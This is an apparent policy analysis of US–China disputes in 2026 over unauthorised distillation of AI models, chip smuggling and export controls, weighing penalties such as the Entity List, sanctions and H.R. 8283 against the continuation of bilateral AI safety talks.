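Smuggling is easier to define. Investigators can trace a chip, the export rules state who needs a licence, and prosecutors do not have to prove that a foreign government was involved. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 that share a pattern of shell companies and false paperwork. Authorities recently arrested a Californian man accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips to China. He faces up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. A court has yet to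 decide whether he is guilty, but the rule it will apply predates the shipments.

In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding of taking large amounts of confidential information from Google, much of it about the company's AI chips, while he worked there in 2022 and 2023. Toner calls him the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. In an insider case like this, investigators can compare the copied files with the employer's own and check whether the employer kept them secret. The Act's economic-espionage offence covers a thief who intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, even if that government never asked for it.

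Investigations can be slow even when there is physical evidence. In 2024, the US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, after noticing signs that sensitive chips might be going to buyers barred from having them. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June they inspected the company's site with Singaporean officials. The Justice Department then took over. Both departments publicly confirmed a criminal investigation in November 2026, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Their statement announced no charges against the company, but mentioned 17 people charged in six other smuggling investigations.

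There are conflicting accounts of what Megaspeed did. An investigation published in October 2025 claimed that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia said that December that its own review had found no evidence of diversion. Singapore's police have opened a separate inquiry, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Megaspeed also gives Chinese firms, including Alibaba, access to data centres. Investigators therefore have to distinguish chips that went to China from chips that stayed in Southeast Asia while Chinese customers used them remotely, which may be lawful. The same distinction applies to Kratsios's July claim that Moonshot used restricted Nvidia hardware in Thailand.

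### China's reply

China's Commerce Ministry answered the advisory the next day. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, the ministry's spokesperson defended distillation as common practice and called the charges groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson also accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power and of applying a double standard, since American companies distil models too. The spokesperson said China would take countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In July the ministry had said that many American AI companies distilled Chinese models.

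The reply is partly right about the law, since no court has settled the question, but it does not address the alleged breaches of contract. The ministry can fairly object that the agencies did not publish the records behind their charges. Calling the charges "groundless" goes too far, though, because Anthropic has described particular campaigns and how it traced them. A convincing denial would have to explain what the accounts in those campaigns were doing.

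Fudan University's analysts add that distillation cannot account for Chinese progress, because companies such as DeepSeek have devised more efficient model designs. Toner agrees that Chinese researchers are innovative. But a company can invent a better design and still train its model on another model's answers without permission, so this innovation is evidence about how much distillation contributed and doesn't settle whether it happened.

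The claim about American companies has some support. Fudan University cites Composer 2, a programming model from the American company behind the coding tool Cursor. After outsiders found the name of a Kimi model in Composer 2's data, a co-founder admitted that the company had built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Cursor trained K2.5's published weights further, which is not distillation. According to Tom's Hardware, the South China Morning Post claims that another American company, Thinking Machines, used Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model, which would be distillation if true.

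One reported case does not establish that "many" American companies do this. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 as an open-weight model for others to use, and neither example involves false accounts or a ban on access. To show a double standard, Beijing would need a case in which an American company broke a Chinese owner's restrictions and Washington defended it.

China has a stronger argument when it points to how American companies built their models. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to a proposed $1.5 billion settlement with authors who accused it of downloading about seven million pirated books. That does not excuse anyone who evades Anthropic's restrictions, but other governments will find it hard to accept a rule that protects a model's answers more strictly than the books used to train it.

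### Who could make an independent finding

An independent examiner would need the model owner's account and traffic data, the identities of the resellers' customers, and records of what the accused developer trained on. The developer would also need a chance to explain the evidence. So far the accusers have kept their records private, and nobody outside the accused companies has seen their training data.

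An American court could order the technology's owner to produce records and let both sides question witnesses. It would struggle to obtain documents from Beijing, and if the Chinese company did not appear, the owner might win without anyone testing its evidence. The US International Trade Commission can block imports that depend on stolen trade secrets, even when the theft happened in China. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the commission's powers cover only physical articles, not data sent over the internet, so the commission could do little about a downloaded model.

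Chinese courts could also hear a case and could more easily obtain a Chinese developer's records, but an American company might doubt that it would get a fair hearing against a national champion. The US government could still follow up on what Chinese officials said in Chengdu by giving them a complete file on one well-documented campaign and asking what they intend to do about it.

A bill before Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would require the executive branch to identify companies responsible for such campaigns within 180 days, and to record their methods and any material help from governments. Just Security expects the process to show how much distillation matters to each laboratory. The result would be more open to scrutiny than a secret file, but the same government would make the finding and decide on penalties.

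A technical panel would be more independent. Each side could choose two specialists, who would together choose a fifth from a third country. The panel could examine records in confidence and publish only its answers to the four questions.

The panel could also run a test without the accused company's help. Suppose a model's owner invents 100 harmless phrases, deposits the list with the panel, and puts the phrases only into answers to suspicious accounts. If the accused company's next model completes 40 of them and comparable models complete none, the accused company's model very probably learned from those answers. The panel would still need account records to find out who bought the answers and whether any official knew.

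## Choosing penalties that can change conduct

Once investigators have shown which company took what, the United States can respond in at least eight ways. The table ranks them roughly by how much they harm the target, although a prison sentence is worse for an engineer than having her employer blacklisted.

**Penalties for illicit transfer, from mildest to most severe**

| Penalty | Who decides | Proof needed | Whom it hits | How it ends |
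|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private protest | State Department | No fixed standard | The government that receives it | Nothing to lift |
| Public attribution | White House, agencies or the model's owner | No fixed standard | The named firms' reputation | A public correction |
| Account ban | The company that runs the model | Its own suspicion | The account holder, and others using the same reseller | The company restores the account |
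| Civil suit | The owner sues and a court decides | More likely than not | The defendant's money and business | Settlement, payment or a court order |
| Prosecution | The Justice Department charges and a court convicts | Probable cause to charge, proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict | Named people and firms | Dropped charges, acquittal, a served sentence or a pardon |
| Entity List | A committee of departments led by Commerce | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts | The named firm and its suppliers | A unanimous vote of the committee |
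| Blocking sanctions | The president and the Treasury | A written record, which may be secret | The firm, companies it owns and anyone who deals with it | The Treasury removes the firm, or the president ends the programme |
| Limits on a whole country | Commerce by rule, or Congress by law | None about any particular firm | Every company based there, and foreign firms that serve them | A new rule or law |

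### What each penalty can reach

Protests and accusations are easy to make, but they have not ended the complaints. The State Department sent Beijing its message in April, and the intelligence agencies named six companies in September. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), in October Anthropic again reported industrial-scale attempts on its models. The company responded with a technical change that stops users from editing a conversation's history, since such edits can expose a model's reasoning.

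Account bans are quick, but resellers plan for them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, found that CloseAI, a Chinese service that relays requests to American models, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary expenses. Lawsuits have a similar weakness. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain, and CNAS points out that such services can reopen under another company's name.

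Prosecutors could charge people who use false credentials with wire fraud, and perhaps with computer misuse. A House committee on China has recommended sending distillation cases to the Justice Department, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. China has no extradition treaty with the United States, so a charge would mainly stop the accused from travelling. That could still matter to a researcher who wants to attend conferences or work abroad.

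Officials mention the Entity List more than any other penalty, but it is poorly suited to punishing distillation. The Commerce Department's export rules do not treat a model's answers sent over the internet as goods, software or technology, so CNAS concludes that a listing might not legally stop an American company from serving a listed firm. A listing would still damage the firm's reputation and make suppliers cautious. But Chinese laboratories already need a licence for the most advanced American chips, so a listing would add fewer restrictions for them than for a company that could buy freely.

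Blocking sanctions would cover payments, hosting and licensing. CNAS also proposes a milder order under the same emergency powers. It would bar American companies from selling AI services to a named firm but would not freeze the firm's property. This order would fit the offence more closely than either the Entity List or full sanctions.

### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters only if its size multiplied by the chance that it will be imposed exceeds the gain from the act. If a laboratory saves $40 million by distilling a competitor's model without permission, for example, that product must exceed $40 million.

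**Expected cost of distilling without permission (invented numbers)**

| Penalty | Cost to the laboratory | Chance | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account bans | $2 million | 90% | $1.8 million |
| Civil suit | $60 million | 5% | $3 million |
| Entity List | $100 million | 20% | $20 million |
| Blocking sanctions | $500 million | 2% | $10 million |
| All four | | | $34.8 million |

The laboratory expects to lose $34.8 million and gain $40 million, so it goes ahead, even though one of the penalties could cost it more than twelve times what it saves. Raising the chance of a listing from 20% to 30% would add $10 million to the expected cost, which would then exceed the gain. Doubling the size of the sanctions would do the same, but it would also hurt more customers and suppliers if the Treasury imposed them.

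Better defences reduce the gain from illicit transfer. If they cut it to $30 million, the penalties in the table would be enough without any increase. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports on a bill that takes this approach by having the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on countering distillation. Such guidance would give Chinese officials little to retaliate against.

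Washington also can't deter a laboratory by threatening to put it on the Entity List if it is already there, which leaves an expected cost of only $14.8 million in this example. Real managers won't have such precise figures, and a government that values a laboratory highly might cover its losses.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

H.R. 8283 would create a procedure for applying penalties that mostly exist already. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 April 2026. According to Just Security, the executive branch's 180-day assessment would identify the companies responsible and those who had supplied them with false accounts. It would also cover the damage and ways of detecting the attacks. A report to Congress would follow 30 days later, with annual updates for three years.

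The State Department would publish the names in an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The committee that runs the Entity List would then have to decide by majority vote whether to add each identified company and some of the affiliates it controls. The president could also block the property of identified companies. The assessment, the public list and the vote would be compulsory, but the penalties would be optional.

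The campaign group FDD Action (2026), which endorses the bill, says it protects closed models, whose owners keep the weights private. The group argues that distilling these models lets Chinese companies get around the chip controls.

The Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) describes a concern that the bill's definition of an attack relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. Companies write those terms and can change them at any time, so a private firm could in effect widen the grounds for federal sanctions. The report suggests limiting the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. It also suggests that Congress require a public summary of the evidence for each name on the sanctions list, because the list could otherwise rest on what the American companies chose to disclose. Both changes would make the bill harder for Beijing to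 dismiss without doing much to weaken it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) put the cost at $35 million through 2031, which is small for a federal programme. Huizenga then proposed adding the text to a larger bill in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). The text had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

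The annual defence bill was the last good opportunity that year. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. Eastland does not mention Huizenga's bill among them. Any bill that has not passed when a new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its supporters would have to introduce it again.

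### Optional or automatic penalties

Just Security argues that optional penalties give a president more bargaining power than automatic ones. A president can delay optional sanctions, attach conditions to them or combine them with diplomacy. Automatic sanctions would apply even if a laboratory closed its false accounts and offered verifiable commitments.

This argument is right about a laboratory that the government has already caught, but it leaves out the effect on laboratories still deciding whether to start. Suppose investigators have a 60% chance of identifying an offender. If listing is automatic and costs the offender $100 million, the expected cost is $60 million, well above the $40 million gain. If the president acts in only one identified case out of three, the chance of being listed falls to 20% and the expected cost to $20 million.

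Events in 2026 suggest that the discount is large. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June a panel of US departments had approved adding those firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Similarly, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that several departments had agreed for months that Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for chip smuggling, belonged on the list, "but Commerce has the pen" (*Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist*, Townhall, 2026). A compulsory vote like the one in H.R. 8283 would not solve this problem unless the government then had to publish the approved listings.

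Holding back a penalty can be good bargaining if the other side concedes something for it. The delay in penalizing DeepSeek may have helped bring about the September summit, but Chinese officials made no firm commitment on distillation in return. Other laboratories could reasonably conclude that diplomacy would protect them too.

A law could combine the advantages of both designs. The penalty would take effect 90 days after the government named a company, unless the president told Congress in writing that the company had met a published condition. The president could use this exception to bargain, while a company that did nothing would know to expect the penalty. A president could still misuse the exception, but would have to do so publicly.

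### What Washington had imposed by December 2026

As of early December 2026, no Chinese AI laboratory is publicly known to have been put on the Entity List or under blocking sanctions for distillation. Zhou found no such listing as of mid-October, and the relevant additions in November concerned chips.

Two of the six accused companies had faced penalties on other grounds. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military. Twenty months later the agencies accused it of distillation, so the listing had evidently not put it out of business. Alibaba was on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Commerce had still approved the sale of 75,000 advanced chips to it by May, though none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

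On 23 November the department added seven entities to the Entity List, including Megaspeed and a Singapore unit of Alibaba. It cited a "significant risk" that they would divert chips to unauthorised users (Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). That ground does not require proof that they had already done so. Alibaba denied ever diverting restricted chips.

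Specialists then disagreed about what the listing would do. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said it would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because Commerce had left out a designation that extends the list's restrictions to goods made abroad. But *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, from Tom's Hardware, says that a separate rule already covers the most advanced chips wherever they are made, and that officials normally refuse licences to listed companies. Because a penalty's name is a poor guide to its severity, officials who want to deter a laboratory should first work out what it would lose under the exact wording they plan to use.

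### The November rule on chips and remote access

The strongest measure of the autumn applied to a whole group of countries. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but many rented time on them in Southeast Asia. On 16 November the Commerce Department released a rule to stop these rentals, and it took effect three days later.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company based in China more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure used in the export rules. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The same limit applies to companies based in Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes. Operators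 cannot avoid it by spreading the work over several linked sites.

The rule also covers chips that are already installed. A data centre in Malaysia that starts renting its machines to a Chinese laboratory next year would need a licence first, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Providers already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers customers who use the machines to train models for a restricted company, so a laboratory can't avoid the rule by hiring somebody else to do its training.

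Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because the Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter export rules.

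The rule may be open to legal challenge. Commerce had advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its export rules, and it had supported a bill that would give it explicit authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads this as a sign that the department thought it needed a new law. The department now says that large rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres that relied on the earlier advice will find that hard to accept.

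The rule may work well as a way of limiting China's computing power, but it gives no laboratory a reason to stop distilling, because a Chinese company that has never opened a false account faces the same limit as one that has opened thousands. The three bills bound for the defence package also treat these companies alike. One would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, another would restrict chipmaking equipment, and the third would require a way to track exported chips. Chinese laboratories also had no influence over one source of the bills' support, a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

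### Why it helps to aim at the firm

Suppose that six laboratories each gain $40 million from distilling, and that Washington threatens to cut off all of China if any of them continues, which would cost each laboratory $200 million. A laboratory that expects the other five to continue will lose the $200 million whatever it does, so stopping would only forfeit its $40 million gain. If each laboratory instead faces a 50% chance of its own $100 million penalty for continuing, stopping saves it $50 million on average, more than the $40 million it gives up.

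The threat to the country makes more sense as pressure on Beijing, which could order all six to stop. That would give up $240 million and save $1.2 billion. But Beijing would have to publicly admit that the accusation was true and be seen giving way to an American threat. A company can settle its own case more quietly, and its government can go on denying any involvement.

Stating what would lift a penalty matters most after the penalty has begun. Suppose a listing costs a laboratory $30 million a year, while distillation earns it $20 million a year. The laboratory may as well keep distilling if nothing it does will get it off the list, but if stopping would get it off, it would give up $20 million a year and recover $30 million.

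The condition for removal must be one that outsiders can check. A laboratory might close its false accounts, let an agreed auditor examine where it bought its training data, and go a year without a new campaign. The committee could promise to vote on removal within 60 days of the auditor's report. Since removal takes a unanimous vote, the departments should agree on the condition before they announce it. Otherwise, one of them could block removal even after the laboratory has met the condition.

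Washington has sometimes eased penalties for reasons unrelated to the companies' conduct. In September 2025 it extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed ones. China's Commerce Ministry called the move "extremely egregious" (Reuters, *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*). Less than two months later, after trade talks, the United States suspended the rule for a year (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). The subsidiaries did not have to change anything. Companies that see this will put their effort into asking Beijing for help.

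### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

The best-known American attempt to change Chinese conduct by threatening penalties concerned hacking. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with breaking into American companies, including Westinghouse and US Steel. China denied the charges and suspended a joint working group on cyber issues. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed the Treasury to block the property of people and companies that knowingly used trade secrets stolen by hackers.

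At the end of August, weeks before Xi's state visit to Washington, American newspapers reported that the administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese companies. Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's senior official for domestic security, to Washington for several days of talks. The two presidents announced an agreement on 25 September, and the United States did not impose the sanctions.

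Each government promised not to carry out or knowingly support hacking that steals business secrets to help its own companies. The promise did not cover spying for national security, so the theft of millions of US government personnel records, discovered earlier that year, would not have broken it.

The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China and found that their break-ins fell from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten a month by May 2016. The fall began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have started it, although the prosecution of the five officers might have.

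The apparent fall in break-ins has other possible explanations. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hackers under central control, and his campaign against corruption made it riskier for officers to sell stolen secrets on the side. Western companies had also been publishing detailed accounts of Chinese operations, which may have led the hackers to work more carefully. FireEye could count only the break-ins it saw, so some of the apparent fall may be break-ins it missed. Part of the hacking also seems to have moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors, who were harder to catch.

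American officials later concluded that China had broken its promise. The US Trade Representative reported in March 2018 that Chinese hacking for commercial gain had continued. In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well outside the agreement. A month later prosecutors charged two men who they said had worked with the Ministry of State Security to steal from dozens of companies, and the Justice Department said the thefts breached the 2015 commitment. China denied it. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and Beijing had less to gain from keeping the promise than in 2015.

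The threat of sanctions very probably brought about the agreement, since Beijing sent a senior official to negotiate within days of the reports. The threat may also have reduced hacking for two or three years. It was aimed at particular companies and ready to use, and Washington could withdraw it without passing a law. A distillation penalty could copy these features. The agreement had no agreed method of checking compliance and no stated penalty for a breach, so the pressure faded after the summit. Compliance with an agreement on distillation could be easier to check, because the owners of American models can at least watch their own traffic and report each quarter on whether campaigns have stopped.

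### The delisting of a police institute in 2023

In 2020 the Commerce Department put a forensic science institute of China's Ministry of Public Security on the Entity List for its part in abuses against Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. Chinese officials complained that the listing also hindered work against illegal drugs, because the institute shared an address with the national narcotics laboratory. But China suspended counter-narcotics cooperation in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, not over the listing.

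When Biden and Xi met in California on 15 November 2023, China agreed to resume the cooperation and act against companies selling the ingredients of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. The Commerce Department took the institute off the list the next day. A joint working group met in Beijing in January 2024, and China put controls on three fentanyl ingredients that September.

Washington got help on a separate problem in exchange for the removal, and got it fairly quickly. A listing can evidently end within a day when both leaders want it to. But nobody claimed that the institute had changed its conduct in Xinjiang, and Republican members of Congress objected to the removal for that reason.

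If the United States took a laboratory off the list in return for a better incident channel, other laboratories would learn that a favour from Beijing could remove the penalty for distillation. The channel might be worth the weaker deterrence, but officials should at least take that loss into account. They can avoid it by not listing institutions whose help they are likely to need.

### Should governments penalise distillation at all?

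CNAS wants stronger action in stages. The Treasury would first block the property of the intermediaries that sell false accounts, and American companies would have to stop supplying AI services to the Chinese developers involved. The developers would face full blocking sanctions only if they continued. The State Department would tell Beijing and the companies beforehand which conduct would trigger each stage. The think tank IAPS also favours a firmer response.

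Intermediaries are good first targets for penalties because they serve many laboratories at once, few of them are seen as national champions, and some of what they do is probably also criminal under local law. But they are easy to replace. CNAS suggests that American companies look for new firms that share staff, payment channels or network equipment with a banned one.

CNAS argues that the evidence is good enough to act on, even though nobody has measured how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories. The argument is fair for steps that take few resources or can be reversed, such as guidance, information sharing and action against resellers. It is weaker for full sanctions, because a mistake would damage an innocent company and be hard to undo.

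Opponents worry about Americans who use Chinese open-weight models, including firms that have built products on them. Just Security, which supports penalties, accepts that blocking sanctions would raise hard questions for these firms and that cloud companies would have to screen many more customers. Suppose a hospital software company in Ohio has adapted a free model from a laboratory that the Treasury then sanctions. The company has paid the laboratory nothing and runs the model on its own machines, but its lawyers might still tell it to stop because the penalties for a mistake are severe. The company would then have to pay for an American model, while the sanctioned laboratory would be barely affected.

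Broad penalties could also lead foreign customers to avoid American technology. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to regulate commercial satellites as weapons, after reports that American companies had helped Chinese rocketry. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He sees the same danger in the new chip bills, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. China was already trying to replace American chips, so the controls can explain only part of that growth. His warning also applies more to limits on a whole country than to a penalty for one laboratory.

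A harder problem for supporters is that a penalty may come too late to take back the gain. When a laboratory publishes its weights, other developers can learn from the model, and Just Security concedes that measures against named companies can't easily stop this second round of copying. Sanctions might still discourage the next campaign.

The Treasury could protect most American users by issuing a general licence on the day it announced any sanctions. A general licence is a standing permission that anyone may rely on. This one could let people keep using weights that the laboratory had already published, as long as they paid it nothing, and give companies with paid contracts perhaps six months to end them. The laboratory would lose its American revenue and partners, but the software company in Ohio could carry on.

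## Keeping safety talks going during a dispute

Penalties like these can end the United States' safety talks with China, even if Washington doesn't mean to connect the two. Keeping the talks separate from the dispute works only if both governments do it, while either can link them alone by cancelling a meeting. A government deciding whether to link them should consider what it could gain, and how well the talks would survive if the other side did so first.

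### Comparing linkage and separation

Linking safety talks to other disputes gives each side the option of withholding its participation. Washington can threaten to leave the AI dialogue until unauthorised distillation stops, and Beijing can refuse to attend until chip controls ease. Linkage can also be an exchange of favours, as when Washington took the Chinese police institute off the Entity List in 2023 and got help against fentanyl. That deal was possible because each government valued what it received more than what it gave up.

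A threat to leave the talks works only if the other side would rather give way than lose them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington values the talks at 30 points and an end to unauthorised distillation at 50. The threat is worth making if Beijing is more than 37.5% likely to give way, because at 37.5% the expected gain equals the expected loss. But if Beijing values the talks at 20 and continued distillation at 40, it will probably let the Americans leave.

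Tying the talks to other issues also means that quarrels unrelated to AI can stop them. If six disputes arise in a year and each has a 10% chance of stopping the talks, the talks have about a 53% chance of lasting the year. If keeping the talks separate cuts the risk to 2% per dispute, that chance rises to about 89%.

A government that separates safety talks from the dispute gives up bargaining power, because it can't use the talks as a reward or a punishment. Its critics can fairly say that Beijing faces no diplomatic consequences for its companies' conduct, although the government can still penalise the companies themselves.

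Making safety talks conditional on the other side's conduct is better when that side needs the talks more, its government can meet the demand quickly and visibly, and a pause would do little harm. Keeping the talks separate from the dispute is better when a pause would hurt both sides or the dispute will take years to settle. A government can also mix the two approaches. It might make joint research depend on better conduct but keep exchanging incident warnings, because a missed warning could do far more damage than a delayed project.

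The nuclear talks of the 1980s show how linking two issues can block an agreement, and how separating them can mean giving up a demand. At Reykjavik in October 1986, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear missiles, but only if the United States limited its work on missile defence. President Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped that condition for intermediate-range missiles, and in December the two countries signed a treaty eliminating them. The treaty did not include the limits on missile defence that he had wanted.

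### The dispute and the talks in 2026

The US and China began these talks while arguing over who was ahead in AI. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two delegations discussed safeguards for the most powerful models. They planned a protocol of best practices for keeping those models away from criminals and terrorists, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). Bessent said he did not think the talks would be happening if China were leading.

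If he was right, chip controls help bring China into talks. A China Daily editorial of 12 November argued the opposite, that Washington contradicted itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting technology exports. Events in 2026 can't settle this disagreement, because the United States kept both its lead and its controls all year.

**The dispute and the talks, May to December 2026**

| Date | Dispute | Talks |
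|---|---|---|
| 14 May | | Delegations in Beijing discuss safeguards for powerful models |
| 22 July | The White House accuses Moonshot, and Bessent warns of sanctions | |
| 30 July | China protests against recent American restrictions | Senior trade officials hold a video call |
| 8–9 September | American agencies accuse six companies, and Beijing threatens countermeasures | |
| 19–20 September | | First AI dialogue, held during trade talks |
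| 25 September | | The White House announces a continuing dialogue and an incident channel |
| 6 November | China protests again | The same trade officials hold another call |
| 16 November | Washington releases its rule on chips and remote access | |
| 19 November | The chip rule takes effect | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 23 November | Washington blacklists Megaspeed and a unit of Alibaba | Farm-trade officials meet in Beijing |
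| 27 November | | Reported date of the next AI dialogue |
| 1 December | Beijing complains of Treasury sanctions on AI start-ups | |

The talks looked most fragile in July. Triolo warned that retaliation could wreck both the dialogue and the summit, but he said in the Reuters report on CTV News that the danger depended on how many Chinese companies Washington punished and how. Beijing was considering its own penalty, which would have limited foreigners' access to Chinese models.

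But on 30 July the vice-premier He Lifeng spoke by video with Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. He expressed serious concern about recent American restrictions, and the two sides agreed to keep using their trade consultations, according to TMTPost, a Chinese technology site relaying state television.

The September advisory did not stop the talks either, and the first AI dialogue took place less than two weeks later. Berkowitz reports that Bessent focused that weekend on setting up the incident channel, and CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reports that he was pleased with the result. The White House announced the agreement 17 days after the agencies made their accusations.

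The chip rule followed in November and took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Beijing had again protested about restrictions in a call on 6 November, The Beijing News reported, but Xi still held the meeting. According to Global Times, he told Trump that the two sides should manage the differences they could not yet resolve and prevent escalation.

### The exchange due in November

The White House said in September that the next round of the bilateral AI dialogue would take place by November, but it is not publicly known whether it did. Only United Daily News reported a confirmed date, 27 November. A 24 November column in the Chinese business magazine Caixin said only that the round was set for that month. As of early December, neither government is known to have announced that the round took place, who attended or what it achieved.

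The lack of news about the AI round makes a delay somewhat more likely, because China's Commerce Ministry confirmed the September dialogue within days. It also announced the farm-trade meeting of 23 and 24 November the day after it ended, as Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* reports, even though that meeting produced no specific agreement. But the two governments may have held the AI round quietly. United Daily News also described the September agreement as a promise to meet in the fourth quarter, in which case a December meeting would still be on time.

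China had earlier been reluctant to discuss the date. On 8 October a reporter asked when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson told the reporter to ask the department in charge, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn. The department and its American counterparts could clear up the uncertainty with a one-page statement.

Some of the planned topics made it to the two presidents. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the countries to exchange practices for testing models and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Nine days later, Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military decisions. Neither government has published rules for applying it or a way of checking them, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti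 nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. No comparable result on testing is known.

### Why did the talks survive?

The talks may have survived because the two governments successfully separated them from the dispute, or because Washington held back its heaviest penalties. In the first case, Washington could sanction a major laboratory and expect the talks to continue, but in the second, the same sanctions might end them.

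Bessent best stated the case for keeping safety talks separate from competition. The Straits Times reported that, after Shenzhen, he said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and promised in the same interview to continue chip restrictions. The timing also supports him, since neither the advisory nor the chip rule stopped the leaders' next meeting.

The structure of the talks counts against this explanation. The trade round that included the first AI dialogue also covered tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment, according to Global Times. Bessent led the American side in both the trade talks and the AI dialogue, and his department would impose any blocking sanctions. He can therefore bargain over safety cooperation, tariffs and sanctions in the same talks, so these subjects are not separate, even if he chooses not to trade one for another.

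There is direct evidence that Washington held back on penalties. It put off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms, suspended its rule on subsidiaries, and by the September summit had not publicly imposed the sanctions it threatened in July. This fits Triolo's warning, which was about penalties rather than accusations.

The chip rule is harder to explain as restraint, because it limits every Chinese AI company's computing power. Beijing may have found it less insulting than sanctions on a famous laboratory, or Xi may have been unwilling to abandon a summit China was hosting three days later. If the November round did not take place, the rule could also have done damage that the summit hid.

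Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reports that on 1 December a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson complained of US Treasury sanctions against Chinese AI start-ups and investors that Washington accuses of stealing trade secrets. The spokesperson gave no names or dates. The start-ups may not be among the six companies, and the alleged theft may not involve distillation. But if the Treasury acted before the Shenzhen meeting, the talks continued despite a heavier penalty than the case for restraint assumes.

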